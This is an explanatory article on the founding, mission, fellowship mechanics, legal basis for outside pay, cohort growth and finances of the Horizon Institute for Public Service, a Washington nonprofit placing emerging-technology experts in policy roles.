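# The Horizon Institute for Public Service: founding, mission and early growth

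## From an Open Philanthropy programme to an independent nonprofit, 2021 to 2023

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a nonprofit organisation in Washington, D.C., that helps people with expertise in artificial intelligence (AI), biotechnology and other emerging technologies move into public policy. Its main programme, the Horizon Fellowship, trains fellows, helps them find a place in a federal agency, congressional office or think tank, and pays them while they work there, usually for a year or two. Remco Zwetsloot and Joan Gass founded Horizon in 2022 to carry on a fellowship that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had announced in 2021. Horizon describes itself as a neutral source of expertise that government lacks, but the POLITICO reporter Brendan Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, described it as part of a network through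 which a wealthy funder pushes its own view of AI risk.

### Fellowships, funders and effective altruism

The Horizon Fellowship follows a model common in Washington. A policy fellow is a specialist, often a scientist or engineer, who works full time in a government office or think tank (the host organisation) for a fixed term, usually paid by an outside body. Bordelon noted that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay fellows who work in Congress and federal agencies. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has long sent scientists to executive branch and congressional offices, and a newer programme, TechCongress, sends technologists to Congress. Offices want more fellows than these programmes can send. When Open Philanthropy set out its own plans in 2021, it noted that 100 offices had been interested in 30 AAAS congressional fellows in 2019,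 and that TechCongress had received seven placement offers for each fellow it selected in 2020.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, pays many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. The grantmaker has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good. Many effective altruists work on global poverty or animal welfare, but others give priority to catastrophic risks, especially engineered pandemics and advanced AI. They often do so because of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Open Philanthropy launched the fellowship to get more people working on US policy related to its longtermist interests in AI and biosecurity.

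Open Philanthropy had already made one large investment of this kind, in the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. It gave CSET $55 million before the center opened in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, according to Bordelon. Zwetsloot was on the team that launched CSET.

### A hiring problem at CSET

Zwetsloot came to technology policy from political science. He studied at Yale and at Oxford, where he earned a doctorate in international relations, and was briefly at OpenAI in 2018 before joining CSET in 2019, according to The Org's career profile, *Remco Zwetsloot*. At CSET he ran a team that studied the AI workforce, focusing on how the United States could get more of the scientists, engineers and product managers it needed to lead in AI, including inside government.

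Zwetsloot had faced a smaller version of the same question at CSET, where he helped recruit the first staff in 2019. In a 2023 interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, he recalled that many applicants knew the technology very well but had no policy experience, which made them risky to hire. It was often easier to hire a policy person and teach them the basics of AI. Zwetsloot thought this was a loss to government as well as to think tanks. He tried to advise the technical applicants and introduce them to people, but there were very few programmes he could send them to.

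A fellowship addresses that risk fairly directly, because the host organisation gets someone with some policy training, pays little or nothing for the trial, and can decide at the end whether to offer a job. Zwetsloot gave this account four years after the events, while raising money for Horizon, so he may have made the history tidier than it was. Still, the figures from AAAS and TechCongress suggest that the demand was real.

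### The trial run

Open Philanthropy announced the Technology Policy Fellowship in the summer of 2021 and took applications until September 15. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy, was the programme officer. A separate project team led by Zwetsloot helped to run the fellowship. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had got to know Open Philanthropy through CSET, and that the funder was keen to support a fellowship "on a trial basis".

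In a public question session that August, a prospective applicant asked whether the fellowship would return. Open Philanthropy replied that it expected to want more programmes like it, but was unsure whether enough suitable people would apply. It was more unsure whether it could find staff and contractors to run something so time-consuming, and said this would be the most likely reason if the fellowship did not return. The work required people who knew both the Washington policy world and Open Philanthropy's priorities, and there were few of them.

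Zwetsloot later recalled that "the plan was always to launch a separate organization". The two statements are compatible if the plan depended on the trial going well, which is roughly how he tells it. In his account, one cycle showed that policy organisations wanted the fellows and that good candidates existed. A separate organisation would also ease the staffing shortage by employing people solely to run the fellowship.

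The organisers chose the first cohort at the end of 2021 and began training in January 2022. All 15 finalists found host organisations and started work that summer in Open Philanthropy's three tracks: the executive branch, Congress and think tanks.

In January 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for this cohort, or about $191,000 per fellow. Fellows earned far less than that because the total also covered grants to some of their host organisations and the other costs of running the programme. Some of the host grants were for fellows' pay, as Open Philanthropy planned to pay some fellows directly, through a scholarship grant, and others through a think tank or partner organisation, depending mostly on what the host needed.

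Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, the call for the second cohort, offered a standard stipend of $105,000 a year, or $70,000 for junior fellows, who are mostly recent graduates. It also offered $15,000 a year for health care, $3,000 for anyone who had to move to Washington, and up to $3,000 a year for professional development. A fellow could therefore cost up to $126,000 in the first year and a junior fellow up to $91,000. The first cohort had 11 fellows and four junior fellows. If they were on the same terms, a full year of stipends and allowances would have cost at most $1.75 million.

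This leaves at least $1.1 million, or about $75,000 per fellow, for everything else. Part of it probably went on one-off costs, such as designing the training and building relationships with host organisations, which were spread over only 15 fellows. Second-year extensions do not seem to explain the gap. When Bordelon asked in 2023 how much Open Philanthropy had spent on the fellows since the first grant, its spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that the number was still in flux and would depend on how many of them extended. This implies that later funding covered the extra year.

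### Incubation and handover

Zwetsloot had never run a nonprofit, and at the start he had no 501(c)(3), a tax-exempt organisation that can receive tax-deductible gifts under US law. Open Philanthropy therefore agreed to incubate the project. It provided the money, the legal entity and the name on the application form, while Zwetsloot's team worked as consultants. Levine told Bordelon that even in this period Open Philanthropy took no active part in screening, training or placing fellows. It did have a formal role in renewing placements, which required its agreement as well as that of the fellow and the host.

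Bordelon wrote that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" Horizon in 2022. Open Philanthropy did provide the funding and a legal home, but this description understates the role of Zwetsloot, who says he brought the idea from CSET and ran the project independently.

The handover happened in stages, so published dates for Horizon's founding differ. Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which reproduces data from Horizon's tax filings, gives only a year of formation, 2022. Horizon's first tax year began on January 1, 2022. A corporation's first tax year normally starts when the corporation does, so Horizon may have existed as a legal entity from about the time the first cohort began training. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, in the charity directory 501c3 Lookup, dates its establishment to September 2022. That is probably when the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) recognised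 its tax exemption, because the charity rater Charity Navigator also puts the IRS ruling in 2022.

Applications for the second cohort opened that summer, still under Open Philanthropy's name, with a deadline of September 15. Horizon took over partway through the selection, so people who had applied to an Open Philanthropy programme in August 2022 became Horizon fellows in 2023. In its filing for 2022, Horizon reported screening and reviewing fellowship applications as its main activity, at a cost of $170,734 out of total spending of $222,005. It reported no grants to individuals or organisations, so it was not yet paying fellows through grants.

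The founders' salaries help narrow down the date. Horizon paid Zwetsloot and Gass $33,750 each in 2022 and $135,692 each in 2023. The first figure is almost exactly a quarter of the second, as it would be if both had joined the payroll around the start of October 2022. The Chronicle's description of Horizon as a "year-old nonprofit" in November 2023 also fits this date. The Chronicle put Horizon's spending in its first year of independence at $2.66 million, which doesn't match its spending for calendar year 2022 or 2023 and probably covers twelve months from late 2022.

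Horizon almost certainly began paying fellows in 2023, when its annual spending passed $4 million. fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026), a profile on a site for charities seeking grants, dates the official launch of operations to 2023. That makes sense as the year when fellows first took up placements under Horizon's name, but the organisation had already been working for some months.

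Open Philanthropy also gave Horizon launch grants, which Zwetsloot described to the Chronicle as "some runway". Horizon took in $11,937,990 in 2022, more than 50 times what it spent that year. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page that collects grants from tax filings, lists $11,837,990 from Good Ventures and $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which together equal Horizon's 2022 income.

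Horizon must have counted the Good Ventures grant as 2022 income, although Grantable and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* both date it to 2023. When the IRS tests whether a charity has broad public support, it leaves out the part of a private donor's gifts that exceeds 2 percent of the charity's total support. For Horizon in 2022, 2 percent was $238,760. Subtracting that from the grant gives $11,599,230, exactly the sum that Horizon left out in its 2022 return. Horizon's first-year money therefore came entirely from Open Philanthropy's side, and Zwetsloot had yet to achieve his aim of making Open Philanthropy one funder among several.

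### Founders, board and staff

Press coverage usually calls Zwetsloot Horizon's co-founder without naming the other founder, Joan Gass. The Good Food Institute, a nonprofit that promotes alternatives to animal products, calls her Horizon's co-founder and managing director in its biography *Joan Gass*, and fundsforNGOs names the same two founders. These are secondary sources, but Horizon's first tax filing supports them. Gass signed it in September 2023 as managing director and treasurer. It lists her as the principal officer, and she earned the same as Zwetsloot from the start.

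Gass has a bachelor's degree from Yale, a business degree from Stanford and a master's in public administration from Harvard. She co-founded an education nonprofit in Uganda and helped the consulting firm Bain and Company open its office in Nigeria. According to The Org's *Joan Gass*, she was later managing director of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the movement's groups and events. That job is a much more direct link to effective altruism than the personal links the Washington Examiner traced through CSET, where Zwetsloot and Horizon's senior director for programmes had both worked.

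Horizon's first board had three voting members: Zwetsloot as president, Gass as treasurer and Helen Toner as secretary. Toner was a colleague of Zwetsloot's from CSET and also sat on OpenAI's board at the time. Horizon counted only one of the three as independent, presumably Toner, since the other two were its only employees. Zwetsloot and Gass, who ran Horizon, could therefore outvote the only independent member, though boards like this are not unusual in a new nonprofit.

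Toner left the board in November 2023, and Horizon's filing for that year also lists two unpaid directors, John Wentzel and Nick Allardice. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director and later the head of the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organisation, sat for a time on a separate advisory board. The staff grew from two to 11 in 2023, according to Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Both founders have stayed, and by June 2026 they were co-executive directors.

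## Horizon's case for its mission and how the fellowship works

Horizon told the IRS in its first tax filing, for 2022, that it helps people learn about government work on emerging technologies and gain experience of it, and that it assists the government "in its search for emerging technology expertise". Siviq, a site that publishes nonprofits' tax data, reproduces this text, and Lucido, a similar site, has the same wording for 2023. In its public description of the fellowship, quoted by the Washington Examiner, Horizon says it aims to train the "next generation of emerging technology policy talent" and to meet policymakers' demand for staff who know technology.

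According to both statements, fellows get a way into a policy career and the government gets expertise. The rules on privately paid staff in Congress and federal agencies depend partly on whether the fellow or the government benefits more.

### The argument for a go-between

Zwetsloot explained Horizon's reasoning to The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2023. Government has to steer technology and deal with its effects on society. In his view, companies cannot do this alone because they are not accountable to the American public, as public servants are. But government often struggles to keep up with new technology because it has too few people who understand it and too little independent advice.

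Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, makes much the same case to donors in its profile of Horizon. It adds that federal hiring is slow and hard to navigate, and that government pays scientists and technologists much less than industry does. It also argues that better technical knowledge protects against both too much regulation and too little, so people who disagree about how strictly to regulate AI could still support Horizon.

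Zwetsloot puts less weight on pay. He thinks many technical people want to contribute and would accept a public salary, but AI engineers in Silicon Valley and biotech entrepreneurs in Boston have a different culture and language from government hiring managers. He said someone had recently compared Horizon's work to a dating app because it brings together people with mutual interests who aren't finding each other.

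If low pay were the main obstacle, a fellowship would only postpone the problem, because fellows would leave when the outside money ran out. But one good introduction could be enough if the main obstacle is that the two sides don't know each other. Zwetsloot's example from the first cohort was a fellow who helped run the Department of Health and Human Services' free COVID test and mask programme, in a new office that might otherwise have had trouble finding staff.

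### Evidence for the talent gap

Part of the case for Horizon is Founders Pledge's statement that less than 1 percent of AI PhD graduates enter government. Founders Pledge gives no source or year for this figure, so it is weak evidence about government in 2026. Even a current figure would be an incomplete measure of the shortage of AI expertise in government, because it would leave out people who join government later in their careers or who learned the subject without a doctorate. Horizon recruits lawyers, historians and doctors as well as engineers, and accepts "deep self-study" as a way of acquiring expertise.

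Founders Pledge also quotes two politicians. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, said that a relative lack of expertise left government "constantly playing catch-up", and Senator Ted Cruz said that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI. These remarks show that members of both parties see a problem, but not how large it is.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's personnel agency, provides some independent support for Horizon's case. Its guidance page *Intergovernment Personnel Act* lists information technology and nursing as examples of "hard-to-fill" fields and encourages agencies to borrow staff from outside to fill such posts. But this is evidence about IT jobs in general, and an agency with plenty of network administrators could still lack anyone who understands how to evaluate an AI model.

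Fellows' placements with host organisations are better evidence of demand. Horizon reports that nearly all fellows find a host and that most receive several offers. But Horizon pays the fellows' salaries, and an office that gladly takes a free AI specialist might still prefer to spend its own money on somebody else. Whether hosts later hire their fellows is a stricter test of demand.

### From application to placement

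Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reprints Horizon's call for applications to the 2027 cohort, due August 30, 2026. Applicants must demonstrate knowledge of their technology, which can come from coursework, jobs, research or policy writing, but they don't need policy experience.

Horizon sorts them into three levels:

- Junior fellows typically have less than three years of full-time work experience and no PhD.
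- Fellows typically have at least three years of relevant experience, or a PhD.
- Senior fellows, a level that Horizon added for 2027, typically have at least 12 years of experience, including extensive leadership experience. Horizon expects them to lead projects and advise senior officials.

Selection starts with written questions and also includes interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Horizon planned to make most of its offers by the end of November 2026.

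Training runs from January to March 2027 and is remote and part time, so fellows can keep their jobs or finish a degree. A Rutgers summary of the call gives the length as ten weeks, about the same as in 2023. Fellows learn how the federal government works and practise policy analysis and memo writing. The training ends with a weekend in Washington, where they meet dozens of people who work on technology policy.

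Fellows then have April and May to find a host. They decide which organisations to pursue, and Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps them prepare for interviews. The fellow and the host must both agree to a placement, so Horizon cannot assign a fellow to an office. It still has some influence over placements, because it selects the fellows and chooses which introductions to make.

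Most placements begin in the summer, when Horizon starts paying the fellow's salary and benefits. The host supervises and directs all of the fellow's work. In 2023, Zwetsloot said placements lasted one or two years and fellows could move to a different kind of host for the second year. For 2027, the first term is 12 months for fellows and senior fellows and six months for junior fellows, and Horizon may renew it once. During the placement, Horizon checks in occasionally, offers career guidance and helps fellows look for full-time jobs.

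### Tracks, citizenship and security clearance

Applicants still choose among the executive branch, Congress and think tanks. Training and matching are the same for all three tracks, but junior fellows can only go to think tanks. Recent graduates who want to work in a Senate office or a federal department therefore have to look outside the fellowship or reapply later.

Fellows must already be eligible to work in the United States. The tracks differ mainly in how open they are to non-citizens. When Open Philanthropy ran the programme in 2021, it told applicants that permanent residents (green card holders) should be eligible to work at any think tank. Congressional offices could legally take permanent residents and even some people on temporary visas, though individual offices might prefer citizens.

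The executive branch was the hardest place for non-citizens to get a placement. Many federal jobs require a security clearance, which non-citizens have difficulty getting, and Open Philanthropy found that executive branch offices were generally hesitant to take them. It therefore expected non-citizens to match most easily with think tanks. These limits matter for a programme that recruits AI specialists, since many who train or work in the United States come from abroad.

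### Pay

Base salaries have risen since 2023, mostly for people in the middle level:

| Level | 2023 | 2026 cohort | 2027 cohort |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Junior fellow | $70,000 | $75,000 | $78,000 |
| Fellow | $105,000 | $113,000 | $130,000 |
| Senior fellow | none | none | $190,000 or more |

For 2027, Horizon adds $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. A fellow can therefore cost up to $153,000 in the first year, compared with $126,000 under the terms Open Philanthropy advertised for the second cohort.

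Zwetsloot said in 2023 that Horizon could not come close to private-sector salaries, but tried hard to pay enough that people wouldn't turn the fellowship down over money. It also didn't want to pay so much that it attracted people who would refuse a government salary afterwards, because it aimed to start fellows on careers in public service.

The $130,000 salary still seems to fit this argument. Most white-collar federal employees are paid on the 15-grade General Schedule. In 2025 its third-highest grade started at about $120,000 in Washington, so a fellow with several years' experience or a PhD could plausibly find a permanent federal job at similar pay. The 15 percent rise from the 2026 cohort suggests, though, that Horizon has become more worried about losing good applicants over money.

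Senior fellows are a harder case because many would have to take a pay cut to stay in government, which Zwetsloot wanted to avoid. The General Schedule's ceiling was $195,200 in 2025, barely above the lowest salary Horizon offers them, and most congressional aides earn far less. But someone who has led a technical team for years may already be giving up a much larger industry salary to become a fellow, which is some evidence of commitment to public service. An experienced adviser may also be worth having for a year even if they then leave, though that is a different argument from Zwetsloot's in 2023.

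### The legal basis for outside pay

A nonprofit needs no special authority to pay someone at a think tank, but federal law generally forbids executive branch employees from taking a salary from anyone else for their government work. Bordelon's explanation was that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act covers fellows in both Congress and federal agencies, and Fortune (2023) and the Washington Examiner repeated it. This is plausible for agencies, with some complications, but almost certainly wrong for congressional offices.

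Congress wrote the Act mainly to let federal, state and local governments lend each other staff, but some nonprofits can take part too. Under the regulations in eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), a nonprofit qualifies if one of its principal functions is to offer services such as advice, research or education to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. The agency that wants the person certifies the nonprofit and signs a written agreement. An assignment can last up to two years, and the parties can agree to extend it by up to two more. According to OPM, the agency may pay all, some or none of the cost, so a host can legally take a fellow without paying anything. Federal conflict-of-interest laws apply to the person on assignment.

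Two of the conditions fit Horizon badly. The first requires people on assignment to have already worked for the lending organisation for at least 90 days in a career position. Horizon's fellows train part time, often while working for somebody else, and Horizon begins paying them only when the placement starts. Horizon could meet this condition if the fellow were lent by another organisation that already employed them. Open Philanthropy planned to pay some of the first cohort through think tanks or partner organisations, which might have made this possible. Horizon could also be relying on a different legal authority for some agencies.

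The other difficulty is the Act's purpose. OPM tells agencies not to offer permanent jobs to people on assignment, and not to use the programme "as a mechanism to facilitate career changes". Helping people change careers is close to what Horizon does. The warning is in OPM's guidance and not in the regulations, so agencies may have some room to interpret it. But it makes the Act an awkward basis for a fellowship meant to lead to a government career.

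The Act's definition of a federal agency, in govinfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, includes some legislative branch agencies, such as the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the Botanic Garden, but not the House, the Senate, their committees or members' personal offices. OPM can add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's office is not much like the agencies listed.

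Congressional fellowships depend instead on the rules of each chamber. Under the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual 2022 Edition* (2022), members may not accept private supplements to the money they receive to run their offices. A House select committee concluded in the late 1970s that free services were as objectionable as cash, but it made an exception for fellowships and similar educational programmes. According to the manual, the programme must primarily benefit the individual's education rather than the member or office, and must not give "undue advantage to special interest groups".

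Horizon can reasonably claim to meet the educational condition. It trains its fellows, and its 2022 filing described the fellowship as "an educational experience" for experts in AI and biotechnology. But its case to donors relies heavily on the government's need for those experts, and the more an office depends on a fellow's knowledge, the harder it is to say that the fellow is the main beneficiary. Critics have also raised conflict-of-interest objections to Horizon, which bear on the condition about special interests.

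Fellows who work in the House but are not paid by it are not House employees. The House Ethics Committee recommends that offices hold them to House rules anyway, but leaves much to each office's discretion. In an agency, someone on assignment under the Act is subject to federal conflict-of-interest law whether or not their supervisor insists on it. Several of the fellows who attracted press attention worked in the Senate, which makes its own ethics rules, so the House exception doesn't cover them.

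### What fellowships cannot replace

Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that fellowships "are not a long-term solution by themselves", because government needs this expertise permanently and in-house, and the programmes are too small for everyone who wants to enter government or all the managers who want to hire them. He told Bordelon that he hoped fellowships like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary. He argued that permanent experts would also make government offices less vulnerable to corporate lobbying.

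A fellowship also does not change the ordinary hiring system. Horizon can place someone in an office quickly and pay them properly for a year or two, but a fellow who wants to stay may then face the slow hiring and lower pay that Founders Pledge described. Having fellows it doesn't have to pay may also make it easier for an office to put off creating a permanent post.

Horizon has tried to reach more people with cheaper programmes. By late 2023 its campus talks and individual career coaching had reached a few hundred people in about a year, and it had just launched a career advice website. It later added the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places people with government or policy experience in executive branch offices as soon as possible.

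La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) advertised the Career Accelerator, a lighter option that runs online from September to May. The program is open to academics who want to do policy projects alongside their research and to experienced policy professionals who want to move into AI. It also offers financial support to mid-career people who need to cover a gap of three to 12 months while moving into AI policy.

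## Growth in fellows, host organisations and money

The fellowship grew from 15 people in 2022 to more than 100 fellows and alumni by July 2026, according to Horizon's call for the 2027 cohort, which Binghamton University reprinted. Horizon's assets reached $20 million at the end of 2024. The published success rates are close to perfect and have no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much difference the fellowship makes to people's careers.

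### The first 15 fellows

Open Philanthropy listed ten of the 15 fellows in the first cohort, in 2022, at think tanks, three in the executive branch and two in Congress. Ten fellows specialised in AI and five in biosecurity.

The executive branch fellows went to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Defense Department's policy office and the Department of Health and Human Services. Both congressional fellows worked in the Senate, one for Senator Martin Heinrich and the other for the Commerce Committee's subcommittee on space and science. Among the think tanks, the Brookings Institution, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Center for Health Security took two fellows each. CSET, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Center for Democracy and Technology took one each.

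Katarina Watney was the only fellow at Health and Human Services, so she is almost certainly the one who helped run the free COVID test and mask programme that Zwetsloot described to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. She joined a new office, the Coordination Operations and Response Element. Watney has a master's degree in public health and had worked as a government contractor on reducing biological and chemical threats. Her placement is good evidence that a fellow can fill an urgent gap, but weaker evidence about emerging technology, because distributing tests and masks mostly means running a large public health operation.

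Max Katz, who went to Heinrich's office, is closer to the kind of fellow Horizon describes in its mission. He has a doctorate in physics and had worked at the chipmaker Nvidia, where he helped the Department of Energy use its supercomputers for research. In the Senate he worked on technology and energy and supported the Senate AI Caucus. An office with an ordinary staff budget would probably have had trouble hiring someone with his background.

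Other fellows worked on quite different subjects. Michael Yang, who had researched algorithmic fairness, joined a project on equity in civic technology at the Center for Democracy and Technology. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that fellows had also studied technology infrastructure in Africa and biotechnology research in Russia.

At least seven of the 15 fellows had already worked for a government agency, a government contractor or a policy organisation. Joseph Keller, for example, had directed congressional and federal relations at the American Psychological Association and had been an AAAS fellow at the National Science Foundation. Krystal Jackson returned to the CSET project where she had held an earlier fellowship. The Technology Policy Fellowship may have given people like them a better post or a new subject, but they might well have stayed in policy without it.

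### Later cohorts and their hosts

The second cohort had 20 fellows, according to Horizon's call for the 2024 cohort, quoted in the forum post *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*. For later years, Horizon's calls give running totals instead of cohort sizes and do not break the totals down by track.

| Year | New fellows | Running total | Some hosts named by then |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 2022 | 15 | 15 | CISA, Defense Department, Senator Heinrich's office |
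| 2023 | 20 | 35 | Department of Homeland Security, House Science Committee, RAND |
| 2024 | at least 15 (estimate) | 50 or more | White House, State Department, Commerce Department |
| 2025 | no separate figure | 85 or more | Department of Energy, House Energy and Commerce Committee |
| 2026 | no separate figure | 100 or more | DARPA, House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party |

The 2024 total of 50 comes from an undated Founders Pledge profile. The figure almost certainly dates from 2024, because the profile refers to Antony Blinken as secretary of state, a post he left in January 2025, and a total of 50 is only possible with a third cohort. If Founders Pledge included the cohort that Open Philanthropy ran, the third cohort must have had at least 15 fellows.

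The 2025 total of "85+" is from *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, Horizon's call for the 2026 cohort. If it includes everyone since 2022, the 2024 and 2025 cohorts had at least 50 fellows between them, or about 25 each. The rise to "100+" the following year suggests a smaller 2026 cohort, perhaps about 15, but both totals are minimums, so it could have been as large as either of the previous two. The newest total may also include people from the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which would leave fewer for the main programme.

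The range of hosts has widened. The first cohort had nobody in the House of Representatives, but fellows have since worked for at least three of its committees. Horizon's call for applicants, *Applications are now open for the 2025 Horizon Fellowship cohort*, also lists House members' personal offices and the White House. Several later hosts deal directly with new technology, including the Energy Department's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies and DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency.

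Horizon chose these examples to attract applicants, so they don't show how many fellows each host took. Most fellows may still go to think tanks, as they did in 2022. The split between think tanks and government matters because Horizon's main argument is that government lacks expertise. A fellow at Brookings can advise officials and may later join an agency, but does not fill a government vacancy.

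### What the published totals count

Horizon counts the Open Philanthropy fellows as its own. In the call for the 2024 cohort, it described the groups of 15 and 20 as its first two cohorts, although Open Philanthropy had selected the 15 before Horizon was running the programme. Including them is reasonable in a history of the fellowship, since Zwetsloot led both versions, but it slightly overstates what Horizon has done as an independent organisation, because a total of 100 fellows would be 85 without them.

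The figures also differ in what they measure. In a job advert on Mediabistro from about mid-2025, Horizon said it had helped more than 75 experts fill roles through the fellowship. In its call for applications that summer, it counted 85 or more "fellows and alumni", which could include people who had joined the programme but not yet started a placement. The advert may also have been a few months older than the call. The early 2026 figure of more than 80 fellows placed since 2022 is lower than the previous summer's, but it fits the narrower definition, which counts only people placed in roles. Because it starts in 2022, it also includes the Open Philanthropy cohort.

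According to Horizon's 2025 review, its programmes have together helped over 150 people into policy work, a much broader count than the fellowship total. In the job advert, Horizon claimed to have helped "hundreds of experts" launch careers in public service, which is hard to reconcile with the review unless the advert used a looser definition. The fellowship total is a better guide to the size of Horizon's main work, because someone who found a job after one advising call has had much less help than a fellow whom Horizon trained and paid for a year.

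### Placement and retention rates

Horizon reported in 2025 that all its fellows had found a host, but its 2026 call gave a matching rate of "nearly 100%". At least one fellow had therefore probably failed to find a host since then, most likely in the 2026 cohort. With more than 100 fellows, a single failure would still leave a rate of about 99 percent.

Either figure is impressive, though less surprising because Horizon chooses its fellows carefully and hosts get them for free. The rate still shows that Horizon is good at judging whom hosts will accept and that its introductions work.

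The figures for what fellows do afterwards need more care:

- Founders Pledge reported, probably in 2024, that 100 percent of those who had finished the fellowship had stayed in policy and public service roles.
- Horizon reported in 2025 that more than 90 percent of its alumni had moved into full-time roles in policy and government. The figure was 100 percent if it also counted those who went to graduate school.
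- In 2026 Horizon again reported over 90 percent in full-time roles, but left out the 100 percent figure.

Founders Pledge's figure is stricter than Horizon's own 100 percent, because Founders Pledge does not mention graduate study. Both figures could be right. Most people who had finished the fellowship when Founders Pledge wrote its profile came from the first two cohorts, and all of them may have been in policy jobs. Founders Pledge could also have counted some students as working in policy. One of Horizon's examples is the Pardee RAND Graduate School, which trains policy analysts, so a fellow who went there could be counted as a student or as working in policy.

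Horizon referred in 2025 to "dozens" of alumni, so the difference between 90 and 100 percent is only a few people. If there were 50 alumni, a rate above 90 percent would mean that at most four were not in full-time policy jobs.

A bigger limitation is that "policy and government" is a broad category. Horizon's examples include alumni at the State Department, the Government Accountability Office and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up. But a fellow who stays at a think tank after a year there also counts as a success. The rate therefore doesn't show how many fellows became permanent government employees, or how often hosts were willing to pay for fellows once Horizon's funding ended.

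The retention rate also doesn't show how many fellows would have gone into policy anyway. Horizon looks for people who want public service careers, and nearly half of the first cohort already had relevant experience. A retention rate of 90 percent would suggest a large effect if only 30 percent of similar people entered policy without the fellowship, but a much smaller one if 80 percent did. Horizon could get a rough estimate by tracking finalists who narrowly missed selection.

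To assess Horizon's effect, Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former fellows and other people in Washington policy. Every fellow it interviewed said Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service, and all planned to continue. This is useful evidence, especially about people who had little idea how to get into policy. But the current fellows depended on Horizon for their pay, and people tend to be generous about a programme that gave them a good start. Founders Pledge concluded that it was too early to assess the effect on careers with confidence, but still recommended Horizon as one of the most promising ways to support new talent in the field.

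### Programmes beside the fellowship

Horizon's cheaper programmes include workshops for students and professionals considering a policy career. With Brown University's Pandemic Center, it ran a weekend in Washington on careers in biotechnology and biosecurity policy. It also held a webinar series with the nonprofit SeedAI and the Scowcroft Center at Texas A&M University, in which speakers described what working in policy is like.

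The careers website, launched in November 2023, had reached more than 70,000 users by about mid-2025, according to the job advert. Horizon had also helped more than 1,000 people through online seminars and individual advising calls, up from a few hundred in late 2023. These numbers don't measure results. Most visitors to a careers website never apply for a job because of it, though even a small fraction of 70,000 would be far more people than the fellowship could take.

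The Career Accelerator, which Horizon launched in April 2025, falls between the website and the fellowship. According to the La Follette School notice, participants get a mentor, policy training, help with applications and introductions to hiring managers. They can use this support to look for internships, part-time or full-time jobs, other fellowships or graduate school places. Horizon does not need to arrange a placement for each participant, which should make the programme easier to expand.

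The Accelerator is not necessarily cheap, however, because Horizon offers up to $100,000 in career development funding per participant, more than a junior fellow's base salary. Presumably few people receive the maximum, and some may need only mentoring. But if many took the full amount, the Accelerator would cost nearly as much per person as the fellowship, without guaranteeing anyone a policy job.

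### Income, spending and reserves

Horizon's spending rose quickly once it began paying fellows. The table combines figures from its tax filings with three estimates.

| Year | Income | Spending | Assets at year end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | $11.9 million | $0.2 million | about $11.7 million (estimate) |
| 2023 | $4.4 million | $4.2 million | about $11.9 million (estimate) |
| 2024 | about $13 million (estimate) | $5.2 million | $20.0 million |

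Horizon's 2022 income includes the $11.8 million from Good Ventures, although grant records date it to 2023, probably because Good Ventures promised the money in 2022 and paid it in 2023. US accounting rules generally require a nonprofit to record a gift as income when the donor makes a firm promise, even if the money arrives later. A private foundation lists the grant in its tax return for the year in which it pays.

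Horizon's assets support this explanation. If Horizon recorded the grant in 2022, it ended that year with about $11.7 million. Adding its 2023 income and subtracting its spending gives $11.9 million at the end of 2023. Grantable reports that Horizon's assets rose by 68.3 percent in 2024, to $20.0 million, which implies the same figure. Adding the Good Ventures payment to Horizon's reported 2023 income would count the same money twice.

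Horizon must have had another very good year for fundraising in 2024. Its assets grew by about $8 million even though it spent $5.2 million, so it probably took in around $13 million. The estimate could be somewhat off if Horizon's debts changed or its investments gained value, but neither is likely to explain most of the increase.

Grantable's figures also suggest that Horizon changed how it spent its money. Its grants to other organisations fell by 86.5 percent in 2024, to $147,000. The figures imply that it made seven grants worth about $1.1 million in 2023, compared with two in 2024. The 2023 grants averaged about $155,000, a plausible amount for a host to employ a fellow for a year and cover its own costs. If that is what they were for, Horizon had largely switched by 2024 from paying fellows through their hosts to paying them directly.

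Open Philanthropy's grant for the first cohort and Horizon's spending through 2024 add up to about $12.5 million, or about $250,000 for each of the 50 fellows in the first three cohorts. This rough estimate includes the careers website and other programmes, but leaves out what the third cohort cost after December 2024. It is higher than the $191,000 per fellow that Open Philanthropy set aside in 2022, partly because some fellows stayed for a second year and Horizon had to build a permanent staff.

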